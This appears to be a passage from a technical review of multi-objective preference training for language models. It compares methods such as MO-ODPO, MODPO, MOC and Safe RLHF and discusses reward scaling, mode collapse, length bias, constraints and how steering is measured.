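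Rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1, as MO-ODPO does, solves only part of this problem, because the label depends on how much each reward differs between two responses to the same prompt. A harmlessness reward might use its full range across a dataset, because some requests are dangerous and others aren't, but hardly vary between two answers to one request. If the typical difference is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.03 for harmlessness, and the two rewards favour different responses, the preferred response changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.09. Lee and colleagues make the general point that the reward that varies most determines the label.

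The measurements here are indirect. Lee and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their reimplementation of MO-ODPO and the fronts still collapsed, so the overall range of the rewards cannot have been the reason. They do not report the differences within pairs. Equal scales can evidently make steering more orderly without making it stronger. Karouzos and Aletras, who train with reinforcement learning, standardised each reward within the group of responses to the same prompt. In the rewriting task on Qwen3.6-27B, this removed three reversals, but five of the eleven settings then had exactly the same mean scores, whereas all eleven were distinct without it. They suggest that the rewrites already kept nearly all of the original wording at those five settings, so different weights produced the same text.

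### Little reward for steering

Even with good labels and equal scales, a policy may gain little by steering. Wang and colleagues state the usual aim of training as maximising the policy's weighted score minus a KL penalty, averaged over the sets of weights drawn in training. The policy that maximises this average depends on which weights are drawn.

Without the penalty, a policy that always scores 0.8 on both helpfulness and harmlessness has a weighted score of 0.8 at every weight. A second policy can also produce responses that score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0). If w is the weight on helpfulness, the more helpful response has a weighted score of 0.2 + 0.8w, which exceeds 0.8 only when w is above 0.75. By symmetry, the more harmless response is the best choice only when w is below 0.25. Over weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the second policy averages 0.85, so learning to steer gains it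 0.05. If the training weights stay between 0.25 and 0.75, it gains nothing.

Adding a policy that has only the two extremes, and always picks the better one, gives the following averages:

| α | One style, always (0.8, 0.8) | Only the two extremes | All three kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.800 | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| 1.5 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.832 |
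| 5.0 | 0.800 | 0.698 | 0.804 |

At α = 0.3, a policy that can't give balanced answers loses only 0.022 compared with full steering. At α = 5, a policy with a single style loses 0.004. A policy therefore loses little by collapsing to the two extremes when α is low, or to one style when α is high. Gupta and colleagues observed one of these failures on each benchmark. Lee and colleagues, using reinforcement learning, also found that α = 5 collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness but worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness.

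The table does not show why a high α is harmless for some pairs of objectives, but the reason may be that the balanced response is weaker for those pairs. If it scored only 0.65 on both objectives, one of the extreme responses would be better at any weight below 0.44 or above 0.56, so even mostly balanced training weights would reward steering. This is a guess, but scoring balanced responses before training could test it.

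A policy with unlimited capacity and training time would maximise the average score by doing its best at each weight separately, so the criterion does not in itself favour collapse. But when one set of parameters serves all the weights, improving the answers at some can make them worse at others. Lee and colleagues prove that maximising the average can then mean neglecting some weights. Suppose 10 per cent of the training weights are hard to serve. A change that adds 0.05 to the score at the other 90 per cent and subtracts 0.05 at the hard ones raises the average by 0.04, although users with the hard weights are worse off.

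This cause applies less directly to MO-ODPO, whose labels record which response scored higher but not by how much. At w = 0.8, the helpful extreme scores only slightly higher than the balanced response (0.84 to 0.80), but that lead counts as much as a large one unless an error in a reward model reverses the label. In that respect, MO-ODPO encourages steering more than reinforcement learning does.

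### The pull of the reference model

The KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model that has had no training on objective weights and hardly responds to them. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on one pair of objectives, then used the prompt alone to give it weights on another pair. Its scores covered four to five times the range that the model without this training covered with the same prompts. Since training starts from the unresponsive model, the policy has to move away from the reference in different directions for different weights, and the penalty applies to each move.

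The exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty shows how much a strong penalty can flatten the response. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and the policy chooses only between these two. As w goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the ideal probability of A changes as follows:

| β | At w = 0.2 | At w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 83% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |

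With β = 1, even a perfectly trained policy would seem to behave almost the same whatever the weights. The MO-ODPO experiments use β = 0.01, which makes the penalty weak enough that the weights can change the policy's behaviour substantially. The same β is a weaker penalty if the rewards have a larger scale, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

Lee and colleagues also identify that the penalty is in effect stronger for a policy that has not yet learned to use its weights. With two objectives and symmetric sampling, each reward has an average weight of one half while the penalty always counts in full, so training such a policy is like training a specialist on one objective with β twice as large. They therefore divided β by the number of objectives, from 0.2 to 0.1 for two and to 0.067 for three, and the fronts improved. However, the smaller β also let the policy move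 further from the reference overall, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the gain may not come from correcting this imbalance.

Gupta and colleagues provide weaker evidence. When they adjusted the scores for distance from the reference model, P-MORL fell behind Rewarded Soups, and they suggest that reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt may need a weaker penalty. Their comparison is more about the quality of the front than its width. The penalty plausibly causes weak steering when β is large, but it is a poor explanation for the collapse of MO-ODPO at β = 0.01.

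### Is collapse only a tuning problem?

Gupta and colleagues write that mode collapse "can be avoided easily" by choosing a suitable distribution for the training weights, without making the front worse. Their experiments support this on the two benchmarks they tested. Each had a value of α that worked, and the two values, 0.7 and 1.0, are fairly close. Trying all five values takes 52 hours at 10.4 hours per run, which is practical for small models.

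But a developer has no rule for predicting the right value of α, since raising it prevents collapse on Anthropic-HH and causes it on TL;DR. Gupta and colleagues considered five values of α, two learning rates and two values of β, and a full grid over these has 20 combinations. With more objectives, a single α may not be enough, because some objectives may need more attention than others. Giving each of three objectives its own parameter, with five candidate values each, makes 125 combinations before including the other settings.

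The reimplementation by Lee and colleagues stayed collapsed throughout their search over α and other settings, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that collapse is easy to avoid. They tried α only at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and did not change the size of the model, so a wider search might have succeeded. But avoiding collapse is hardly easy if a reasonable search fails to do it.

Tuning α also cannot fix every cause. It changes how often each weight comes up, and so how much a policy gains by steering, but not the share of weight-sensitive pairs that the starting model produces or the weight at which a given pair changes order. A developer can check both before training by sampling pairs of responses from the starting model, scoring them with the reward models and calculating the weight at which each pair changes order. If most of the changes happen at weights below 0.1, the rewards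 need rescaling. If the order rarely changes, no value of α will help, and the developer should first ask whether the objectives conflict enough to need steering.

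## When a small response to the weights is correct

If one response is best on every objective, a good model should give that response regardless of the weights. For example, it should answer a question about how to bake bread the same way at a helpfulness weight of 0.1 as at 0.9, because a more cautious answer would be no safer.

Test prompts usually mix such questions with contentious ones. Suppose a perfect model's harmlessness score varies by 0.75 on contentious prompts and not at all on the others. If one prompt in ten is contentious, the model's span averaged over all prompts is only 0.075. A model that responds only weakly to the weights on every prompt could have the same span.

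The correct behaviour can also barely change over part of the weight range. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that a policy optimised for one set of weights can be nearly the best for many others. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, they tried 14 of 61 candidate settings and kept six policies to serve all the rest. In their two-objective example, the prompt asks whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Equal weights produced nearly the same reply as putting all the weight on one objective, while weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 produced a different one. Behaviour therefore need not change evenly across the weight range.

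### Comparing the policy with specialists

To find out how much a model should respond to the weights, a developer can train two specialists, one at each extreme of the weights, from the same starting model and with the same reward models. If the specialists answer differently but the conditioned policy answers alike at both extremes, the policy has collapsed. If the specialists also answer alike, changing the weights should have little effect.

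For example, suppose the helpful specialist scores 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.20 on harmlessness, and the harmless specialist scores the reverse. A conditioned policy that scores 0.60 on both, whatever the weights, falls 0.35 short of each specialist on that specialist's objective. If the specialists instead score (0.90, 0.88) and (0.89, 0.90), a policy that always scores (0.90, 0.89) falls short by at most 0.01, which doesn't need fixing.

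The developer can conclude that there is a trade-off only if each specialist beats the other on its own objective. Each was trained with zero weight on the other objective, so it may score badly there even if one policy could do well on both. For example, if the helpful specialist scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.30 on harmlessness, and the harmless specialist scores 0.90 on both, the harmless one can serve everyone.

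Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO, their conditioned policy, to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for general quality and another for faithfulness to the post. Its summaries were nearly identical at every setting of the weights. Specialists trained separately for each setting also differed only slightly, so MAESTRO's small response to the weights was close to the best this training could produce.

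Their explanation is that the two objectives barely conflict, since the reward models agreed on 44 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected of unrelated scores. This is not quite convincing, because the preferred summary in the other 56 per cent of pairs still depends on the weights. The agreement rate also does not measure whether the model can write summaries that do well on both rewards, which is what matters. The specialists might also be alike because a strong KL penalty or a short training run kept them all near the starting model. A developer should therefore check that each specialist improved on its own objective before trusting the comparison.

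The test is practical for small models. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on BeaverTails, training one specialist for each of two objectives took 18.5 GPU-hours, about twice as many as training MAESTRO took.

### Predicting conflict before training

Predicting the trade-off before training any of these models would take less compute. David Tsoi and Esra Dönmez of the University of Stuttgart looked for a way to do this in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. They used MODPO, the offline method that trains a separate model for each weight, so a model's failure to condition on the weights could not hide a trade-off.

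Their data came from two collections of rated responses. In HelpSteer, people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with each of the other objectives, which gave seven pairs. For verbosity, they trained towards both longer and shorter answers.

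For each pair they made two measurements before training with MODPO:

- The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in the dataset for which the two objectives favour different responses, leaving out ties.
- The reference correlation comes from the reference model's own answers to 400 prompts. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several objectives, rates each answer on both, and the measurement is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

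A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez then trained models at five or six weights per setting and compared their ArmoRM scores with those of the reference model:

| Paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | All five |
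| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | All five |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two of five |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | One of six |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

On HelpSteer the predictions were good. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and the rest on correctness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Both scores then fell as the weight on helpfulness increased, reaching 0.668 and 0.674 at a weight of 0.8. A steerability test would count a reversal in helpfulness at every step. But the model trained at 0.1 was better than the other four on both objectives, so a developer should give everyone that model and offer no choice of weight.

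Concision did trade off against helpfulness. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average answer grew from 41 words to 275 and the helpfulness score rose from 0.573 to 0.690. Some users will want the short answers and others the long ones, so an adjustable weight is useful here.

The two measurements gave different results for concision. Human raters usually found the longer response in a pair more helpful, so the conflict rate was high. But ArmoRM gave slightly lower helpfulness scores to the reference model's longer answers. About 40 per cent of the model's answers repeated a four-word sequence, so the long ones may have been padded. The conflict rate was the better guide here, but one pair of objectives is not enough to show which measurement is better in general.

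To test whether conflicting pairs cause the trade-off, Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the second objective's reward model on those pairs alone. When the second objective was instruction following, the resulting MODPO model at a weight of 0.2 improved slightly on instruction following but not on helpfulness. Training on only the pairs that agreed had the opposite effect. The two subsets differ in size and content, so these results suggest, but do not establish, that conflicting pairs cause the trade-off.

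### Why the prediction failed on UltraFeedback

All three UltraFeedback pairs looked compatible, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference model on the second objective. The trained models' answers had also become much longer, averaging between about 600 and 970 words, compared with 234 for the reference. At least 88 per cent of their answers contained a repeated four-word sequence, compared with 48 per cent of the reference's.

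Tsoi and Dönmez therefore had the same models answer again, with a penalty on repeated words and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. Average length fell by 59 per cent and the scores rose sharply. On HelpSteer, the same change cut length by 49 per cent and hardly moved the scores. The scores on the second objective for UltraFeedback were:

| Second objective | Reference, original | Trained models, original | Reference, repetition limited | Trained models, repetition limited |
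|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.532 | 0.392–0.424 | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction following | 0.515 | 0.395–0.437 | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.602 | 0.419–0.507 | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

Helpfulness also rose above the reference at every weight. So the conflict disappeared for honesty and instruction following, although honesty improved only slightly. The conflict shrank for truthfulness but remained. Repetition explains much of the failed prediction, but not all of it.

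It is also unclear how inaccurate the original scores were. An answer that repeats itself for 900 words is worse, so ArmoRM's lower score may have been correct. Limiting repetition changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length, and the same reward model scored both versions. Tsoi and Dönmez acknowledge that only an independent evaluator could determine how far the original scores were wrong.

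They suggest that the long answers came from the training data. GPT-4's ratings followed length more closely than the human ratings did, and HelpSteer's raters had a separate scale for verbosity. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's tendency to favour longer or shorter answers regardless of quality. AI judges vary in this respect. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was slightly weaker.

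Human data can have the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among those annotators choose, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training against such a reward model amplifies the bias. Correcting for length can do harm, because longer answers are sometimes better. Two corrections reviewed in the same paper weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward models less accurate. In one test in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction instead raised the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44.

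For a model with adjustable weights, the effect of a length bias depends on which rewards have it. If both rewards favour length, both scores rise with answer length, and the objectives look more compatible than they are. If only one does, its weight partly controls how long the answers are. Reporting the average length at each weight setting would reveal the second problem, but detecting the first requires comparing answers of similar length.

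The contrast between human and AI ratings comes from one dataset of each kind. Tsoi and Dönmez also used different starting models for the two, LLaMA-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, and trained them for different numbers of steps. Even the length limit on training examples affected the results. When they cut it from 2,048 tokens to 512, which removed about two-thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, the correctness models at weights of 0.6 and above scored below the reference on both objectives. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure on UltraFeedback.

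### Filling the gaps between trained models

Where a trade-off is real, users may want weights for which no model has been trained. In a second study, on helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to avoid training more models, which were to use the existing model with the nearest weight or to average the LoRA adapters of the models on either side. Their finer set of models had weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and their coarser set had 0, 0.5 and 1. They used a reward score for helpfulness and a cost score for harm to compare the results with models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

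| Method | Average gap in reward | Average gap in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest model, finer set | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest model, coarser set | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merged adapters | 1.11 | 1.18 |

These averages leave out the target of 0.5, which the coarser set already contains. Between weights of 0 and 1, the reward varied by about 11 points and the cost by about 16, so merging came within roughly a tenth of the full range on both. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that both methods are useful but neither reliably matches direct training.

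The comparison is less fair to the nearest-model method than it looks. Every target lay exactly halfway between two models in the finer set, and the method always broke ties by taking the lower weight. Taking the higher weight would have cut the gap in cost to 0.8, smaller than merging's, but raised the gap in reward to 2.1. A fair test would need targets closer to one model than the other.

The directly trained models are also an unreliable standard for comparison. The one trained at 0.9 was less helpful than the one at 0.8, and the one at 0.7 was less helpful than the one at 0.6. The merged models became more helpful at each successive target. Some of the gap between merging and direct training may therefore be variation between training runs, but Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so they could not measure that variation.

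Both studies used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, only two objectives at a time, and only reward models for scoring. The measurements are still worth making because they require few resources, but a developer who relies on them should also check answer length and train at least a few models to test the prediction.

### Objectives as constraints

Tsoi and Dönmez argue that a weight offers users a false choice when the objectives reinforce each other. Other objectives do conflict, but arguably users should not be able to adjust their weights either. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper, separates objectives that users may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes safety and legality as possible "vertical vetoes", which override helpfulness instead of being weighed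 against it.

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. A constraint prevents this by limiting harm first and then maximising helpfulness within that limit. Suppose a developer requires a harmlessness score of at least 4 for the replies about the locked car. Full instructions score 1, so they are excluded. The most helpful remaining reply names the tools but omits the steps. The constraint selects this reply, which no weighted sum could do.

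Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a language model this way. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. From these labels, a cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The aim was to maximise the reward for helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because this is hard to ensure for every possible response, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Training then seeks the policy that solves

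min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −average reward + λ × (average cost + d) ]

A positive d makes the limit stricter. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At λ = 3, the effective weights are 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness. Such a constraint is therefore still a weight, but training sets that weight to meet the limit, and the user cannot change it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets the multiplier without retraining the model, for instance when choosing the best of several sampled responses.

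In this scheme, a cost of zero separates safe from unsafe. Tsoi and Dönmez used a cost model of the same family to score their second study. Of their eleven trained models, only the one with no weight on helpfulness had an average cost below zero. A developer who imposed the constraint on those prompts would have had to withdraw the other ten.

A limit on average cost is much weaker than a veto. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the policy passes a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is clearly harmful. The safe replies offset the harmful one, much as helpfulness can offset harm in a weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that training does not guarantee that the policy meets even the average limit, and adds statistical tests to give a probabilistic guarantee.

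A strict constraint also makes errors in the cost model more damaging. If that model wrongly scores an answer about yogurt as harmful, the answer can still have the highest weighted sum because it is helpful, but a veto on each response rules it out at every weight.

People also disagree about where the limit should be. A locksmith's supplier and a school, for example, may reasonably want different limits. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) objects to training one set of universal principles into a model for everyone, partly because changing the principles means retraining. Letting the operator choose the threshold would meet this objection, but it would make the constraint another adjustable setting. That setting would still be easier to interpret than a weight, because "no reply with a cost above zero" describes the result, while "0.75 on harmlessness" describes only how harmlessness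 is traded against the other objectives.

Constraints are most justified where nearly everyone agrees that some replies are unacceptable and the cost model can reliably detect them. Weights can then govern the choice among the remaining replies. On prompts where the limit rules out all but one kind of reply, changing the weights should hardly affect what the model does. Testers should count the replies that break the limit at each setting as well as average the scores, because the average can be acceptable even when a few replies are dangerous.

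## Training a model to match its weights

Some training methods use objective weights as targets and reward a policy when its scores agree with them, even though the weights, unlike limits on harm, do not specify a result.

Training for agreement penalises a policy that ignores its weights more than training for a high weighted score does. Such a policy may lose very little weighted score, as the expected-score calculation showed. But its scores stay the same when the weights change, and no single pair of scores agrees with both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so it must miss at least one of these targets badly.

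The drawback is that agreement can also count against good answers. Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, and take three responses with invented scores between 0 and 1. The last column gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the scores and the weights:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score | Helpfulness as share of total | Mean squared error |
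|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 56% | 0.130 |
| Exact match | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 80% | 0 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 80% | 0.085 |

The weak response's scores are in exactly the requested four-to-one proportion, but it is worse than the strong response on both objectives. Mean squared error depends on the level of the scores as well as their proportion, so it distinguishes the weak response from the exact match. Hardly any user who wants both qualities would rank the weak response above the strong one, but mean squared error does, because the strong response's harmlessness score is too high for a weight of 0.2.

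### How MOC works

*One Model for All*, by He and colleagues, proposes MOC (Multi-Objective Control), which combines the two aims. In its ideal form, MOC maximises every reward while keeping the policy's average rewards close to the weights at every weight setting used in training. It applies this constraint to the rewards rather than the training losses because a loss can fall without the answers improving.

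With two objectives, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw one of eleven settings of the weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and write it in front of the user's request, with a marker for each objective followed by its weight.
2. Sample a response from the current policy and score it with both reward models.
3. Rescale the two scores so that they are comparable with the weights.
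4. Estimate the response's advantage on each objective, meaning how much better it did than the policy was expected to do.
5. If the mean squared error between the rescaled scores and the weights exceeds a threshold of 0.1, add a penalty.
6. Update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

When the penalty applies, the advantage on objective k enters the update multiplied by

c₁ × w_k − c₂ × (R_k − w_k)

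where w_k is the weight, R_k is the rescaled score, and c₁ and c₂ are non-negative numbers that sum to one. The c₁ part is the ordinary weighted sum, which pushes every score up. The c₂ part pushes a score towards its weight, which means downwards if the score is above it. Take weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a response with a rescaled score of 1 on both objectives, and c₁ = c₂ = 0.5. The multiplier is then 0.3 for helpfulness and −0.3 for harmlessness, so the update makes the model more helpful and deliberately less harmless. An ordinary weighted sum would have raised both.

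MOC recomputes c₁ and c₂ for each response to make the combined signal as small as possible. MGDA-Decoupled uses a similar rule to find its coefficients. In theory, the shortest combination of two gradients is a direction that improves both aims, unless its length is zero, in which case no small change improves both. Finding it for a language model would require extra passes through the network, so He and colleagues derive an upper bound that can be computed from the advantages alone. This keeps the computing requirements close to those of ordinary RLHF, and they could train a seven-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

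Once the scores match the weights to within the threshold, the penalty is zero, and the smallest combination puts all the emphasis on that zero term. As printed, the formula would then stop raising the scores, although the implementation may handle this case separately.

### What the rescaling asks for

The rescaling in step 3 matters more than it might seem. He and colleagues use

rescaled score = (score − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1

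An average response therefore gets 1, and a response two standard deviations below average gets 0. Since no weight exceeds 1, the constraint never requires a better-than-average score. Under this formula, a user who sets both weights to 0.5 is asking for answers one standard deviation below average on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The policy cannot meet these targets across the whole range. The running mean follows the policy's own scores, so if those scores stay level or rise, their rescaled average is about 1 or higher, while the weights average 0.5 over the eleven settings. This gap makes the mean squared error at least 0.25 on average, well above the threshold of 0.1.

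So the penalty probably works more as a constant force than as a target that the policy reaches, and the force is strongest on whichever objective has the lower weight. This could well widen the front, since it makes the updates for different weights differ more. It also leaves the weighted sum in the c₁ part as MOC's only protection against matching the weights by getting worse at every objective.

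### Evidence that MOC follows its weights

He and colleagues first tried MOC on a simple game in which an agent either fishes or gathers wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time and an episode lasts 200 steps, so an agent can collect at most 100 items on average, in any mixture. MOC collected nearly this many, in close to the requested proportions. Separate agents trained on weighted sums mostly specialised in one activity.

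Those agents were succeeding at their task. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, gathering 100 wood earns 60 points, while gathering 60 wood and 40 fish earns only 52. The game shows why someone might prefer matching, but it is the easiest case for it, because the total amount gathered is the same for every mixture.

For language, they trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using small reward models based on GPT-2. They compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and specialists trained at five settings of the weights. To measure order they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

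| Measure | Objectives | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Specialists | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Humour, helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Hypervolume | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| Rank correlation | Humour, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

He and colleagues write that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on rank correlation, but the specialists equalled it and Rewarded Soups came close. MOC's clear advantage is in hypervolume. Its single model more than doubled the specialists' hypervolume for humour and helpfulness, which is surprising because each specialist had only one balance to learn. MOC benefits a little from covering eleven settings instead of five, but the specialists may also have been poorly tuned.

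The rank correlation is also an incomplete check on matching. He and colleagues calculate it from each point's angle from a fixed reference point, so it depends on the balance between the two scores and not on how high they are. A model could give poor answers at every setting and still get a perfect correlation.

One sample question for MOC is how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOC's answer is to approach slowly or distract the animal with food. With all the weight on humour, its answer is a really big hat. At equal weights, its answer is enchantments and leather armour, which is a joke that offers little help. The three answers differ, but the equal-weight answer is not obviously a compromise between the other two.

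The tests on unseen weights used four random groups of settings. MOC had a perfect rank correlation in every group for both pairs of objectives, while Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. MOC's hypervolume was also higher in every group. This is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised eleven separate styles. The test was mild, though, because the training weights were 0.1 apart, so no test setting was more than 0.05 from a trained one.

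Matching the weights was harder with three objectives. For harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, MOC's rank correlations were 0.83, 0.51 and 0.65, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for Rewards-in-Context. Raising the weight on helpfulness would still usually make the model more helpful, but with many exceptions. Results may depend on the model and the set-up, since the version of MOC that Karouzos and Aletras later built was less responsive to the weights than a plain prompted policy on Qwen3.5-9B.

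### Does the weighted sum protect quality?

The most informative experiment removed each part of MOC in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B with harmlessness and helpfulness. Kendall's correlation over eleven settings converts directly into a number of correctly ordered pairs:

| Training signal | Hypervolume | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 10.91 | 0.96 | 54 of 55 |
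| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 | 43 of 55 |
| Matching penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 | 28 of 55 |

When trained with only the matching penalty, the model had a low hypervolume, and its answers followed the weights no better than chance. The low hypervolume is expected because the rescaling sets targets below an average response's scores on nearly every objective, so the penalty mostly pushes scores down. As the policy gets worse, the running mean falls, and the targets fall with it. The failure to follow the weights is more surprising, since He and colleagues included this penalty specifically to provide control. Perhaps the answers became so poor that the weights no longer made a consistent difference.

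The weighted sum is therefore necessary, and adding the penalty to it improved both measures. This suggests that matching the weights need not make the answers worse overall. But hypervolume also increases with a wider spread, so it can rise even if the balanced answers get worse. The experiment also gives only one result for each version and no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

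A more direct test would compare MOC's weighted score at each setting with that of a specialist trained for the same weights. If MOC's scores were closer to the requested proportions but its weighted score was lower, the difference would be the loss in weighted score from matching the weights. He and colleagues report neither this comparison nor how far the achieved scores are from the weights in their tables. Their results show that the combination works better than either part alone, but not that it avoids the problem of the strong and weak responses at particular weights.

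### Training on steering error

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, trained a model on agreement alone, but with a different kind of target. The model rewrites a text to reach a given level of an attribute, such as formality. They measure each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed formula. Reading difficulty depends on words per sentence and syllables per word, and formality depends on the mix of parts of speech.

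Steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested levels and the levels in the rewritten text. Chang and colleagues also split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement, so it measures side effects.

For example, suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The steering error is 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.25, because the model fell short by a quarter of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.71, because formality changed as much as difficulty did.

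Side effects like this were common before any fine-tuning. With four attributes, Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models generally reduced miscalibration much more than side effects. When asked for harder texts, they also tended to write more formal ones. Telling a model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with online reinforcement learning, using the negative of the squared steering error as the reward. Training covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. For every request, the model wrote 64 versions, and training used the eight best and the eight worst. An extra term made the gap in probability between two versions proportional to the gap in their errors, so the training signal retained the size of the difference, which MO-ODPO's labels discard.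 On 1,024 requests about texts not used in training, the average results were:

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

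Training on the full error reduced it by 60 per cent and did better than picking the best of 128 attempts from the original model. Nearly all the gain came from moving the requested attribute by the right amount. Side effects did not improve and rose slightly as a share of movement, from 0.147 to 0.160.

That small rise is partly because the original model returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, which ignored the request but caused no side effects. The trained model never did this. Training on orthogonality alone again shows the danger of a partial target, because it almost eliminated side effects but left the requested attribute further from its target than before.

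Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes at once, which it had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 for requests to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap closed mainly because results got worse on the same-direction requests, which had been easier, while results on the opposite-direction requests barely improved.

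For example, when asked to make one news story less formal, the trained model added adverbs and interjections, including the phrase "totally getting roasted". Formality fell sharply, but the added words lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6. The example also suggests that the model had learned what the formula counts as informal, which may differ from what readers consider informal. The test used the same formulas as the training, so the improvement in steering error may overstate the improvement that readers would notice.

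### Relative weights and absolute levels

Karouzos and Aletras distinguish methods where the user requests scores or attribute levels from methods where the user sets relative priorities. They place Rewards-in-Context in the first group, along with SteerLM, which trains a model on responses labelled with their attributes.

An absolute level suits an attribute that has no best value, such as reading difficulty. A leaflet for patients should be easy to read, but a legal contract may need to be harder. Missing the requested level in either direction is an error, so training the model to match it doesn't conflict with quality. More helpfulness or harmlessness, however, is nearly always welcome. If a user asks for 0.7 on both and the model can reach 0.8 on both, an exact match makes the response less helpful and less harmless than it could be.

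A user who sets absolute levels can also request levels the model can't reach, as with Rewards-in-Context. Chang and colleagues avoid some impossible requests by keeping every target within the range of each attribute. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the limits depend on the prompt, and nobody knows them in advance.

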